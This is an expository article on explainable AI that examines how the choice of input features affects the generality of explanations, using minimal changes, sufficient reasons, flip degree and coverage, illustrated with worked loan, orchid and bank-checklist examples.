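# How the choice of input features limits the generality of explanations of a model's decisions

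## Explanations in terms of input features, and what makes one general

An explanation of a machine-learning model's decision usually names some of the case's features. A *feature* is one of the quantities that describe a case, such as a column of a table, a pixel of an image or a word of a text. People choose these quantities, and their choice affects the explanation. For example, the same loan refusal may be explained by the applicant's low yearly income or by their low pay last March, but the yearly figure is much more likely to explain the next refusal as well.

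An explanation in terms of input features treats a model as a function from feature values to a decision. Darwiche (2023) takes this view of classifiers, the models that sort cases into a fixed set of classes, in *Logic for Explainable AI*. A classifier may be a decision tree or a neural network, and it may compute probabilities internally, but the explanation depends only on which decision the classifier gives for each input.

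*Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) describes a woman who earns €50,000 a year and is refused a bank loan. The bank truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned €100,000, but doesn't mention that a man on her current salary would also have got it.

A very small model can produce both facts. Suppose its four input features are income (either €50,000 or €100,000), sex, whether the applicant has a fraud conviction, and whether a court has overturned that conviction. The model approves men and anyone earning €100,000, unless they have a conviction that still stands. Only applicants with a conviction can have one overturned, so there are twelve possible applicants, and the model approves six of them.

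### Raw data, model input and what people see

A real bank would start from raw data on the woman, perhaps a year of account entries that include twelve salary payments. An engineer adds up the payments and rescales the sum, so the model receives her income as something like −0.4, meaning somewhat below the average applicant's. The letter she receives gives the amount in euros. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) call these three descriptions the original, the model-ready and the interpretable feature space. Engineers put most of their effort into getting from the original to the model-ready form, and an explanation then uses the model-ready features unless somebody translates it.

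The translation can be quite mechanical. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows one attribution of a predicted house price in two versions. In the model-ready version, the neighbourhood's median income is 1.23 and the location is a latitude and a longitude. In the translated version, the income is $34,231 and the block of houses is in San Bruno, near the bay. Undoing a rescaling does not change each feature's share in the prediction. Other steps cannot be undone. Once an engineer has merged several features into one, it may not be possible to divide the merged feature's share among them.

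People can also build a second description of the case from scratch for human readers, called an *interpretable representation*, and give the explanation in its terms whatever features the model uses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished this representation from the model's features when they introduced LIME, a widely used explanation method. A text classifier may work on long vectors of numbers that stand for words, while the explanation lists which words are present. For a loan application, *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) suggests "stable income", "low debt-to-income ratio" and "proof of address", each either present or absent. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, point out that the representation directly controls the type of explanation and how hard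 it is to understand, but that many explanation tools still use a default.

Features also differ in level. Low-level features, such as a pixel or one month's pay, are close to the raw data. High-level features, such as a wheel or a year's income, summarise many low-level ones. A high-level feature that people have a name for, such as "late payment", is a *concept*.

### Minimal changes, sufficient reasons and attributions

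The bank's reply to the woman is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have happened had something been different. It describes a *minimal change*, which is a set of features whose alteration changes the decision when altering only some of them would not. An example is "Raise your income to €100,000 and you get the loan." Altering both her income and her sex would also get her the loan, but that change is not minimal, because either alteration alone is enough. Other authors use the terms contrastive explanations or necessary reasons. When a model can reach more than two decisions, the person asking has to name the one she wants instead. Darwiche imagines a bank that can grant a large loan, grant a small loan or decline, and a minimal change to a successful small-loan application may lead to either of the other outcomes.

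A *sufficient reason* is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that no longer guarantees it if any value is removed. The woman's sufficient reason is "a woman on €50,000", because the model would refuse her whatever her court record. Neither value alone guarantees refusal, since the model lends to women on €100,000 and to men on €50,000. Logicians also call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation or a prime-implicant explanation.

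An *attribution* gives each feature a number for its share in the decision. SHAP, a method from game theory, calculates this number by averaging a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be introduced. Suppose the benchmark is a man with an income of €100,000 and a clean record, who gets the loan. The model still grants the loan if only the woman's income or only her sex is introduced into his application, but refuses it if both are. Whichever is introduced second causes the refusal, and each is second in half of the orders, so the attribution is −½ for income, −½ for sex and 0 for court record. LIME instead makes many variations of the case by switching off parts of the interpretable representation, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum with few terms to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the original.

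All of these are *local* explanations, meaning that each explains one decision. A *global* explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. For the toy bank, the one-sentence lending rule is a complete global explanation. Real applications can have hundreds or thousands of features, and Asher and colleagues warn that a global explanation may then be impossible to compute in practice. Even a good local explanation can't replace it, because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, features that matter near one case may not matter across the model, and vice versa. A partial solution is to collect many local explanations and keep a few that together account for most cases. *ExplainReduce* (2025) does this, and also requires that similar cases generally get similar explanations.

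### Coverage and generality

The *generality* of an explanation is how far an explanation of one decision also holds for other cases. It is usually measured by *coverage*. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) defines coverage as the set of cases to which an explanation applies. A sufficient reason covers every possible case with the feature values it lists, so anyone can determine its coverage from the reason itself. For example, "a woman on €50,000" covers three of the twelve possible applicants, and those three make up half of all refusals.

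Two explanations can be equally correct but differ in coverage. Cooper and Amgoud consider a classifier that outputs yes for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "she is pregnant" guarantees that output, and so does "she is a woman". Only women can be pregnant in their example, so the second explanation covers everyone the first does, plus women who are not pregnant. Cooper and Amgoud therefore keep only the second.

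The bank's minimal change does worse because it doesn't state which applicants it covers. "Raise your income to €100,000" holds for another woman on €50,000 whose conviction a court has overturned, but it fails for one whose conviction stands, and she cannot tell this from the sentence. Counterfactual explanations are short because they leave everything else about the applicant unstated. Attributions are even harder to apply to other cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) raised this objection to their own method, LIME, in *Nothing Else Matters*. Even where LIME's weights are faithful near the case being explained, a reader cannot easily tell which other cases count as near.

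Their remedy was the *anchor*, an if-then rule under which the model's decision almost always stays the same when the rest of the case varies. They call the share of covered cases with the same decision the rule's precision, and they look for the shortest rule whose precision reaches a set level, 95% in most of their tests. A longer rule can be so specific that only the explained case meets it, which makes it perfectly precise but useless. A rule made of the woman's entire file, for example, would cover only one applicant in twelve. They trained models made of 400 decision trees each on two public datasets, one on salaries and one on hospital readmissions. Two short rules covered 65% of the cases in the first and 81% in the second, with high precision. So a complicated model can have general explanations, at least when the features are familiar table columns, although they describe these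 datasets as good conditions for the method.

Coverage also depends on which cases one counts as possible. Darwiche reports a neural network that tells handwritten zeros from ones in images of 256 pixels. One sufficient reason for a "zero" consists of three white pixels, meaning that the network classifies any image with those pixels white as a zero. If every pixel is either black or white, that reason covers one in eight of all possible images, but almost none of them are images anybody would write. Counting only real cases avoids this problem, but a dataset may hold too few cases for a fair test. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) therefore generates 100 artificial variations of each case, in addition to counting the share of a dataset that falls within an explanation's ranges of values. Explanations derived from a dataset can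 also fail outside it. In Cooper and Amgoud's illustration, a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, but the second explanation fails for the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs.

### Rival explanations, flips and the claim about features

Two minimal changes would reverse the woman's refusal, one to her income and one to her sex. Asher and colleagues call such a decision *overdetermined*, and the word fits a decision with two or more sufficient reasons equally well. Her refusal is overdetermined only in the first sense, because it has just one sufficient reason. If she also had a fraud conviction that still stood, the refusal would have two, since the conviction would guarantee it by itself.

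When a decision is overdetermined, the explainer can choose which causes to mention. Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are used to picking out one or two causes. A bank that mentions only income therefore gives a true answer of the normal kind, while concealing that its model treats women differently. Asher and colleagues are most concerned about this danger.

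Their other sign of trouble is the *flip*, a change in the model's decision as features are altered one after another, with none changed back. The refused woman gets the loan if she has €100,000. If she then has a fraud conviction, the model refuses her, and if a court overturns the conviction, she gets the loan again. This sequence has three flips. The *flip degree* of a case is the greatest number of flips that any such sequence starting from it produces. When it is high, a short explanation is a poor guide to cases only slightly further away.

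Asher and colleagues take a low flip degree with few overdeterminations as the mark of a more general explanation. When the flip degree is high and there are many overdeterminations, they suspect, among other things, a bad choice of input features, and write that "too low level or unintuitive features could lead to lack of generality". They offer this as a possibility; it follows a proof about flips, but nothing in that proof concerns the choice of features. The longer journal version, *Counterfactual Models for Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, De Lara and colleagues, 2022), keeps the sentence, including the word "could".

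They have reason to suspect the features, because splitting one feature into several can multiply the number of explanations. If we replace the woman's yearly income with twelve monthly features, each recording whether her pay reached a certain level, and count any six good months as a high income, then with no good months she has 924 minimal changes through pay alone, one for every choice of six months out of twelve, where the yearly feature gave her one. Cooper and Amgoud construct the same pattern for sufficient reasons. In their example, one feature is true exactly when about half of the others are. The number of explanations in terms of the others grows exponentially, yet the single summary feature covers every case that any of them covers. This matters in practice because, according to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales,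 Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), methods that compute exact sufficient reasons and minimal changes had worked only on low-level features such as pixels.

But the original loan example counts against any simple version of the claim. Income, sex and a fraud conviction are all high-level features that anybody understands, yet the refusal is overdetermined and flips three times because of the bank's lending rule. A high count alone therefore doesn't show that the features are at fault, and Asher and colleagues propose using such counts to judge the model as well as its input.

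Being too low level and being unintuitive are also separate faults. An income of −0.4 is a high-level feature in an unintuitive form. Writing it as €50,000 helps the woman a great deal, but it does not remove any minimal change or flip, because the model still makes the same decisions about the same twelve applicants. Merging twelve months into a year reduces the number of rival explanations, but it can also remove information the model was using.

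## Counting the overdeterminations and flips around a decision

Counting minimal changes and flips requires defining what it means to alter a case. Asher and colleagues describe a case as a list of yes/no features and define the distance between two cases as the number of features on which they differ. A feature with more than two values can be rewritten as several yes/no features. Using this distance assumes that the features are independent of each other and cover everything that matters. Asher and colleagues admit that both assumptions are false for typical learning algorithms, but make them to keep the problem concrete. However, dependence between features can itself raise the counts.

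The distance also determines when a counterfactual is true. Asher and colleagues adopt the philosopher David Lewis's theory, in which "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in the cases closest to the actual one in which A holds. If A gives new values to some yes/no features, there is exactly one closest case, in which all the other features stay the same. In the closest case in which the refused woman earns €100,000, she still has no fraud conviction, so the bank's statement about her income is true even though a conviction would bring the refusal back. Flips are possible because a counterfactual can be true despite such an exception, which would make a general rule such as "everyone on €100,000 gets the loan" false.

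### Minimal changes and the complete local explanation

An overdetermined decision has at least two minimal changes, and these can differ in size. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small decision tree that recognises Cattleya orchids from four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth. For a plant with all four, the classification changes if we alter the growth habit alone, fragrance and leaves together, or fragrance and flower size together. These are the three minimal changes, one of size one and two of size two.

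The *complete local explanation* of a loan refusal is the collection of all true statements of the form "if these features had been different, you would have got the loan". Each set of changes leads to exactly one case, so the explanation lists every case that gets the loan, described by how it differs from the applicant. Because this list can be enormous, Asher and colleagues also define a version limited to cases within a chosen distance of the applicant. They argue that beyond some distance the altered case is a different person rather than a variant of the applicant.

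The list of minimal changes is much shorter, and the flip degree determines whether it can replace the complete explanation. Asher and colleagues call a model *nearly constant* around a case if, after a minimal change alters the decision, no further alterations restore the old one. The flip degree is then 1, and a set of alterations changes the decision if and only if it contains a minimal change.

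### Twelve months of pay

Suppose a bank looks only at whether an applicant's pay was good in each of the last twelve months, and grants the loan if at least eight months were good. There are twelve yes/no features and 2¹² = 4,096 possible cases, of which 794 get the loan.

An applicant with five good months needs three more. She can choose them from her seven bad months in C(7,3) = 35 ways, and each choice is a minimal change. Her flip degree is 10. To reach it, turn three bad months into good ones, then alternate between spoiling a good month and repairing a bad one until all twelve features have changed. The number of good months runs as follows:

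5, 6, 7, **8**, 7, **8**, 7, **8**, 7, **8**, 7, **8**, 7

She gets the loan at each figure in bold, and the decision changes at each of the last ten steps. No order of alterations can change the decision more often, because she still has fewer than eight good months after any two alterations.

An applicant with no good months has far more minimal changes, C(12,8) = 495, because changing any eight months to good gets him the loan. But his flip degree is only 1, because he has no good month to turn bad, so each change either brings him closer to the loan or, once he qualifies, keeps him qualified.

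The table gives the same counts for other applicants. The last column shows how many of the 4,096 cases the list of minimal changes gets wrong when used as a general rule, "anyone who differs from this applicant in at least these months gets the opposite decision".

| Good months | Decision | Minimal changes | Flip degree | Cases the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | refused | 495 | 1 | 0 |
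| 2 | refused | 210 | 5 | 750 |
| 5 | refused | 35 | 10 | 2,374 |
| 7 | refused | 5 | 10 | 3,174 |
| 8 | granted | 8 | 9 | 778 |
| 12 | granted | 792 | 1 | 0 |

The number of flips determines whether the list of minimal changes holds for other cases, and the number of overdeterminations determines how long the list is. The applicant with seven good months has only five minimal changes ("one more good month, in any of these five"), which fit in a short letter. Applied to other people's applications, they give the wrong decision more than three times in four, because they hold only when the other seven months are good. The applicant with no good months has 495 minimal changes, which are too many to read but give the correct decision in every possible case.

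For the applicant with five good months, adding one alteration to a minimal change can undo its effect. Of the 210 sets of four alterations that contain one of her minimal changes, only the 35 that repair a fourth bad month lead to the loan. The other 175 repair three bad months and spoil a good one, which leaves her with seven good months.

If a single feature, "at least eight good months", replaces the twelve, every applicant has one minimal change and a flip degree of 1, and the minimal change settles both of the cases that remain possible. The model still makes the same decisions, so the 35 or 495 minimal changes and the ten flips came entirely from describing pay by the month. This is the strongest kind of support that an example can give to Asher and colleagues' suspicion about low-level features, but the example is convenient because the single feature is the bank's rule itself. Any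 model whose decision depends on only one yes/no feature scores 1 on both measures, so good scores alone don't show that the feature is a good choice.

### Flips and the shape of the region

Asher and colleagues also connect flips with geometry. According to their Proposition 4, the applicant's flip degree is at most 2 if and only if the region of all cases around her that get the same decision as she does is *convex*. A convex region contains everything that lies between any two of its members. With yes/no features, a case lies between two others if it is on a shortest path from one to the other, where each step changes one feature.

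The paper only sketches the proof. The following check is not in the paper and needs just two features. Here 00 is the actual case, 10 and 01 are the cases with one feature altered, and 11 is the case with both altered.

- **The decision changes only if both features are altered.** The region consists of 00, 10 and 01. The flip degree is 1, because only the last step of any sequence can change the decision. But 11 lies on a shortest path from 10 to 01 and is outside the region, so the region is not convex.
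- **The decision changes if exactly one feature is altered.** The region consists of 00 and 11. The flip degree is 2, because the decision changes at the first step and changes back at the second. Both 10 and 01 lie between the two members and are outside the region, so again it is not convex.

Both models have a flip degree of at most 2 and a region that is not convex, so the proposition is false as stated. Two features allow only two alterations, and therefore at most two flips, so the proposition would imply that every region on two features is convex. The proposition still fails if convexity is defined by straight lines. The cases are then corners of a cube, and no corner lies on the straight line between two others, so every region is convex however many flips there are.

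The other half of the proposition, that many flips imply a non-convex region, is true, and two flips are enough. If a sequence of alterations flips the decision twice, it leaves the region and comes back. The region then contains the starting case and the case where the sequence returns, but not a case between them. The converse is false, because a region can be non-convex without producing many flips.

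A flip degree of 1 means that the region contains every shortest path from the case being explained to any other member of the region. This is weaker than convexity, because a shortest path between two other members may leave the region, as the path from 10 to 01 does in the first model. The weaker property is enough for explaining one decision, since every statement in the explanation starts from that case.

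The correction matters for anyone who uses a flip degree threshold to judge explanations. Asher and colleagues write that, given Proposition 4, a low flip degree turns a complete local explanation into a global one. For the list of minimal changes, this holds when the flip degree is 1 but can fail when it is 2. In the second model, the minimal changes are "alter the first feature" and "alter the second feature", and applying that list to the input 11 gives the wrong answer.

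### How a true explanation can leave out a biased factor

The bank in the loan example could avoid mentioning sex because the refusal was overdetermined. Asher and colleagues say, roughly, that a decision has a biased dependency on a factor such as sex if changing that factor changes the decision for the actual applicant and for at least one variation of her. The factor need not be a recorded feature, as long as some combination of recorded features identifies the same people. For example, a bank that records forms of address but not sex can still treat women differently, because "Ms or Mrs" identifies them.

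Low-level features make it easier to hide a bias. Suppose the bank uses sex as a feature alongside the twelve months of pay, and requires eight good months from women but only five from men. A woman with five good months now has 36 minimal changes, 35 to her pay and one to her sex. If the bank picks one at random, it has a 1 in 36 chance of mentioning sex. If a single feature gives the number of good months instead, she has two minimal changes, "more good months" and "a man", and a random choice reveals the bias half of the time.

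She would do better to ask for a sufficient reason. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, point out that a feature can change a decision by itself exactly when it appears in every sufficient reason for that decision. If changing her sex alone would get her the loan, then no set of facts that omits her sex can guarantee a refusal. Her refusal has 21 sufficient reasons, each made of five bad months and the fact that she is a woman, so whichever one the bank chooses has to mention her sex.

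That protection is weaker for a factor that matters only in combination with others. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature appears in some minimal change if and only if it appears in some sufficient reason. But an explanation that gives only one sufficient reason may leave that feature out. The orchid has two sufficient reasons: fragrance with growth habit, and leaves with flower size and growth habit. Someone given only the second would not learn that fragrance matters.

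Asher and colleagues ask how hard it is for an applicant to find the rest when the bank does not want to tell her. They treat the search as a game in which only the bank can run the model, and the result depends on what the applicant is allowed to ask. She wins when she has changes that both resolve what surprised her about the decision and expose every prejudicial factor affecting it.

If she can only ask for another change, the bank may answer with any it has not yet used. In the worst case she has to go through all sets of alterations up to the chosen distance, and their number grows exponentially. With a limit of three alterations, there are 298 sets for twelve features and 166,750 for 100 features. In the example with 36 minimal changes, a bank that offers only minimal changes can give her 35 true explanations about pay before it has to mention her sex.

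The applicant's task is easier if she can name the features to change, because she can then ask directly whether a man with her pay would have got the loan. Asher and colleagues prove that the general search is still hard. It is among the hardest problems in a class called *polynomial local search*, where one improves an answer step by step until no neighbouring answer is better. Each step is quick, but the search can take very many steps. More overdeterminations and a higher flip degree typically add to the work, since each extra minimal change or flip may require another such search.

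The easiest game for the applicant lets her make a claim, such as "my salary should have been enough", which the bank must correct or complete. In the paper's example, the bank has to reply that her salary would have been enough if she were white. The number of moves grows only in proportion to the number of changes she needs to learn. This result assumes a rule that forces the bank to answer such challenges cooperatively, so it supports giving applicants the right to those answers but doesn't describe what banks do.

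### Counting on a model with few features

For a model with up to about twenty features, anyone who can run it can get both counts exactly. First fix one alternative value for each feature. A yes/no feature has only one, but for an amount of money somebody has to choose, and the counts can depend on the choice, so it should be reported with them. Then:

1. Run the model on every combination of actual and alternative values, and note where the decision differs from the original one.
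2. Go through the combinations from the fewest alterations to the most. A combination is a minimal change if the decision differs there and no smaller part of the combination had already changed it. It is not enough to check the parts that are one alteration smaller, because the decision may have changed earlier and then changed back.
3. To count flips, give the original case a score of 0. For each other combination, look at every combination with one alteration fewer, take its score, and add 1 if the two decisions differ. Keep the highest result. The score of the combination in which everything is altered is the flip degree.

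Twelve features require 4,096 runs of the model and 24,576 comparisons, which a computer can do easily. Twenty features require about a million runs, and thirty require about a billion.

### Counting minimal changes when there are many features

With more features, one can use the model's structure instead of checking every combination. In a decision tree, each end point with the other decision gives one candidate change, which consists of the features one would have to alter to get there. Every minimal change is among these candidates, so there can't be more minimal changes than end points. Audemard and colleagues prove that one can list all the minimal changes in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The number of sufficient reasons, however, can grow exponentially even for a tree, and a single image of a handwritten digit had hundreds of billions of them.

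Sufficient reasons and minimal changes are closely linked, which makes it possible to count both in more complicated models. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that every sufficient reason is a *minimal hitting set* of the minimal changes, meaning a set that includes at least one feature from each change and no unnecessary features. Every minimal change is likewise a minimal hitting set of the sufficient reasons. Facts about an applicant guarantee a refusal only if they block every route to the loan, and they block a route by fixing one of its features. For the orchid, the routes are growth habit, fragrance with leaves, and fragrance with flower size. Blocking all three requires fixing growth habit and either fragrance or both leaves and flower size, which gives the two sufficient reasons above. The link holds when the changes can lead to any other decision, but not when they must lead to one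 particular decision out of several.

A program can use this link to find all the minimal changes and sufficient reasons. It keeps a list of each, both empty at the start. In each round, it proposes a set of features that includes at least one feature from every minimal change on its list and does not contain a sufficient reason it has already found. It then checks whether fixing those features guarantees the decision. If so, the set is a new sufficient reason. If not, some case has the same values for those features but gets the other decision, and the program trims the set of features that differ to a new minimal change. When no sets are left to propose, both lists are complete. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) uses a similar procedure for finite automata, which are models that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it.

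Ignatiev, Asher and colleagues used such a procedure to list every explanation of every decision on six public datasets, with models that combine 50 small decision trees per class. The average number of minimal changes per decision ranged from 2.0 on the Lending dataset to 66.8 on the German credit dataset, and the average number of sufficient reasons from 1.8 to 59.2 on the same two. Listing the explanations took between 0.1 and 17 seconds per decision on average. So overdetermination is normal in models of tables, and its extent varies more than thirtyfold between datasets even with the same type of model. A count of 20 therefore means little unless it is compared with the count for the same decisions described in other features.

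Researchers should also report which kind of explanation they counted. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* notes that if the explanations of one kind have no features in common, the number of the other kind is exponential. Suppose there are ten separate pairs of features, and altering both features in any pair changes the decision. There are then ten minimal changes, but each sufficient reason takes one feature from every pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons.

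When a list is too long to print, Audemard and colleagues suggest summarizing it by giving the features that appear in every sufficient reason, those that appear in at least one, and how often each appears. For the woman with five good months who faces the stricter rule, her sex appears in all 21 sufficient reasons, each of her seven bad months in 15, and her good months in none.

### Sampling flips when there are many features

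Flips have no comparable shortcut. The natural method is to put the features in a random order, alter them one at a time, run the model after each alteration and count how often the decision changes. The highest count across many orders is a lower bound on the flip degree.

Sampling random orders can be a poor way to find the largest number of flips. For the applicant with five good months, the number of flips depends only on the order in which good and bad months come up. There are 792 equally likely patterns, and only one gives ten flips. A random order gives about two on average. A 95% chance of seeing ten would take nearly 2,400 random orders, or about 28,000 runs of the model, while the exhaustive method needs 4,096 runs.

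Theoretical computer scientists have studied the same problem under another name. A function of yes/no inputs is *k-monotone* if its value alternates at most *k* times as inputs change from no to yes one after another. If "yes" means "altered" and the function records whether the decision has changed, then a *k*-monotone function has a flip degree of at most *k*. *Testing k-Monotonicity* (2016) began the study of how many runs it takes to tell such functions from those that are far from *k*-monotone. Grigorescu, Kumar and Wimmer (2017), in *Flipping out with many flips*, analysed the test that uses random orders. They constructed functions on which a random order almost never reveals the excess flips, even though removing those flips would require changing the function's value on a constant fraction of all cases. The flips in these functions depend on a small group of features, and a random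 order is unlikely to alter enough of them at the right moment.

Grigorescu and colleagues conclude that even distinguishing functions with at most two flips from functions with many more can take a number of runs that grows exponentially with roughly the square root of the number of features. The result covers tests that choose all their cases in advance and never reject a function with at most two flips. It also describes the worst case, and a real lending model may be much easier to test. But it rules out any general guarantee that a low sampled count means a low flip degree.

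A search that reacts to the model's answers can do much better on ordinary examples. At each step, it tries altering each remaining feature and chooses one that flips the decision, or a random one if none does. For the applicant with five good months, this finds all ten flips in about one attempt in three, using at most 78 model runs per attempt. The result is still a lower bound. It makes sense to report it with the average over random orders, which a modest sample estimates well and which shows how unstable the decision is under typical alterations, not just the worst sequence.

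Sampled orders also yield minimal changes for a model that one can run but not analyse. One alters features in a sampled order until the decision flips, then restores them one by one, keeping each restoration only if the new decision remains. The features still altered form a minimal change if no smaller subset of them changes the decision. The number of distinct minimal changes found this way is again only a lower bound on the total.

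Nobody in this line of work has yet used such counts to test the claim about features. Asher and colleagues report no experiment on the level of features, either in the original paper or in the 2022 journal version. The follow-up by De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2024), instead addresses how to construct realistic counterfactual cases without a causal model. Ignatiev and colleagues counted explanations for six datasets, but used only one set of features for each. A direct test would keep the decisions fixed, describe the same cases once in low-level and once in high-level features, and compare the counts of overdeterminations and flips under the two descriptions.

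## Finding out whether the features are to blame

A decision can have many explanations, or flip many times, for at least three reasons. Some features may determine others, so that several explanations are the same fact in different words. The model may have learned a rule with several sufficient conditions. Or the model may behave irregularly between its training examples. Only the first is clearly a problem with the choice of features. A rule with many conditions needs a good summary, and an irregular model needs more data or different training.

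### Features that determine one another

The usual definition of a sufficient reason treats every combination of feature values as possible. Cooper and Amgoud point out that in real applications the features almost always constrain each other. One of their examples is that if it rains, the road is certainly wet.

Checking explanations only against possible cases, a correction other researchers had already proposed, can add explanations. Suppose a model approves an outdoor event when, and only when, it is not raining, and the two features are rain and a wet road. If all four combinations count as possible, only "it is not raining" guarantees approval. Once we exclude rain on a dry road, "the road is dry" guarantees approval too, although the model does not use that feature. Cooper and Amgoud call such an explanation superfluous.

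Comparing coverage rules out explanations that are narrower than they need to be. One explanation *subsumes* another if it applies to every possible case the other applies to. "It is not raining" subsumes "the road is dry" because it applies to all days with a dry road, and also to days when the road is wet for a reason other than rain. A *coverage-based explanation* is a set of the case's feature values that guarantees the decision in every possible case that has those values, where no other such set covers all the same cases and more. Anyone with a correct explanation can look for a broader one, switch to it and repeat. This takes at most as many rounds as there are features.

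Sometimes two explanations cover the same cases. For example, one may use two low-level features and the other a single high-level feature that is true exactly when both of those are. Cooper and Amgoud then keep only one explanation, but their definition does not determine which, so the explainer can choose the one that readers will understand.

In the paper's example of a single summary feature, the model's decision depends only on the last of *n* yes/no features. That feature is true exactly when at least *k* of the others are, where *k* is half of *n*, rounded down. If *n* = 13 and all thirteen features are true, any six of the first twelve guarantee the decision, so there are C(12,6) = 924 such explanations. The paper gives the number as C(*n*,*k*), which would be 1,716 here, but the summary feature is not one of the features to choose from.

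| Cases checked | Broader explanations replace narrower ones | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All 8,192 combinations | No | 1 |
| The 4,096 possible cases | No | 925 |
| The 4,096 possible cases | Yes | 1 |

The 925 explanations are the 924 sets of six and the summary feature. Each set of six covers 64 of the possible cases, while the summary feature covers 2,510, including every case that any of the sets covers. The comparison therefore leaves only the summary feature.

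This method can only choose among features that somebody has already defined. If we delete the summary feature and let the model count the other twelve itself, there are again 924 sufficient reasons, and none subsumes another. A sharp fall in the number of sufficient reasons shows that the description already contains a better feature. The features may still be to blame if the number stays high, because the right summary may be missing.

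Minimal changes also need separate treatment. If we ignore the constraint, the only minimal change to the case is to alter the summary feature. But no possible case differs from this one in that feature alone. At least seven of the other twelve features must change too, leaving at most five true, and there are C(12,7) = 792 ways to choose the seven. A count that respects the constraint can therefore be much higher than one that ignores it, even for a model that uses a single feature.

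Coverage-based explanations are also harder to compute. A single possible case that has the listed values but gets another decision is enough to refute an ordinary sufficient reason. Confirming a coverage-based explanation also requires ruling out every broader explanation, each with its own search for a counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this puts the problem one level higher in the standard ranking of hard problems. Their result is for the worst case, and they report no experiments on real tables.

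They also offer a faster version that checks only a sample of cases. With *m* cases and *n* features, the time to find an ordinary explanation grows in proportion to *mn*², and the time to find a coverage-based one in proportion to *m*²*n*². For 10,000 cases and 20 features, that is roughly 4 million steps against 40 billion. However, a small sample can suggest a constraint that doesn't exist, so the result may be wrong outside the sample, like the explanation that failed for the platypus. In another example, a model outputs yes if features 1 and 2 are both true or if features 3 and 4 are. In a sample of six cases, feature 2 happens to be true whenever feature 1 is, so feature 1 alone wrongly passes as a sufficient reason.

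### Rules with several sufficient conditions

A high count can also come from independent features that everybody understands. Even a decision tree small enough to read in full can give one case exponentially many sufficient reasons, which may be more than anyone can read. Audemard and colleagues prove that the number can still be exponential if we count only the shortest reasons.

A bank's checklist can show how this happens. Suppose the bank makes ten checks in order. If the applicant passes a check, the bank goes on to the next. If she fails one, the bank looks for a waiver for that check, and grants the loan at once if she has one and refuses it at once if she doesn't. An applicant who passes all ten checks gets the loan if she answers one last question correctly. As a decision tree, this checklist has 21 features and 43 nodes, but the bank uses at most eleven of the features for any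 one applicant.

An applicant who passes every check, holds every waiver and answers the last question correctly again has 1,024 sufficient reasons, because each check and its waiver work like one of the ten separate pairs described earlier. Each reason consists of the last answer and, for every check, either the pass or the waiver. She has only eleven minimal changes, one for the last answer and one for each pair.

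The count of 1,024 is a fact about the bank's rule. Coverage does not reduce it, because no feature determines another and no explanation subsumes another. Merging each check with its waiver into "passed or waived" would leave a single sufficient reason but misdescribe the model, because an applicant who fails the first check and has its waiver gets the loan at once, even if she would have failed the second check and had no waiver for it.

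Very shallow trees can have the same problem. If a tree contains 31 different questions but each case goes through only five of them, a case can have 1,806 sufficient reasons. This happens when every branch of the tree, including those the case does not reach, would lead to the same decision for that case.

For such rules, one can keep the features and summarise the explanations. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use the *complete reason*, a single logical formula that stands for all the sufficient reasons at once. Their example is Luna, who applies to an academic programme. This is not her first application. Her hometown is rich, her grades are good, she has worked before, and she passed the entrance exam. The classifier admits her, and she has four sufficient reasons:

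- rich hometown, exam and good grades
- rich hometown, exam and work experience
- rich hometown, exam and an earlier application
- rich hometown, good grades and work experience

The complete reason combines the sufficient reasons. For Luna, it is that she comes from a rich hometown and has either both good grades and work experience, or the exam plus at least one of good grades, work experience and an earlier application. This clearly shows that she could not have got in without the rich hometown, and Darwiche and Ji call this dependence a bias. For the bank's checklist, the complete reason is "the right last answer and, for each check, a pass or a waiver". It mentions each of the 21 features once, whereas the full list of sufficient reasons mentions features 11,264 times. Darwiche and Ji show how to write down the complete reason directly from a decision tree.

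### Models that behave irregularly between data points

A model must give a decision for every case, even those unlike its training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues trained two models on the same two features of iris flowers in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019). Both were 78% accurate on new flowers. One model, a random forest, put a small square of one class inside another class's region. The other, a support vector classifier, assigned a class to a distant corner where there were no data. Since the features and accuracy were the same, these different oddities must have come from the models.

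A minimal change can easily lead into such a region. Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual case *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case and the decision stays the same all along the path. An unjustified case lies in an isolated pocket that contains no correctly classified training case.

The test for pockets starts from the case to be explained and finds the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in another class. It then generates many random cases no further away than that one, runs the model on each, and groups those that get the other decision by linking close neighbours. A group linked to the training case is justified. For the remaining groups, the test searches further out, one training case at a time, until each group either joins a real case or stops growing. Groups that stop growing first are unjustified.

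In an artificial two-class dataset, they explained a decision by a forest of only three trees. Although the forest was 98% accurate on new cases, the test found a pocket near the case where the forest predicted the other class but there were no training cases. Such pockets also produce flips, because any path from the case through the pocket to a real case of the other class changes the decision at least three times: when it enters the pocket, when it leaves, and when it enters the other class's main region.

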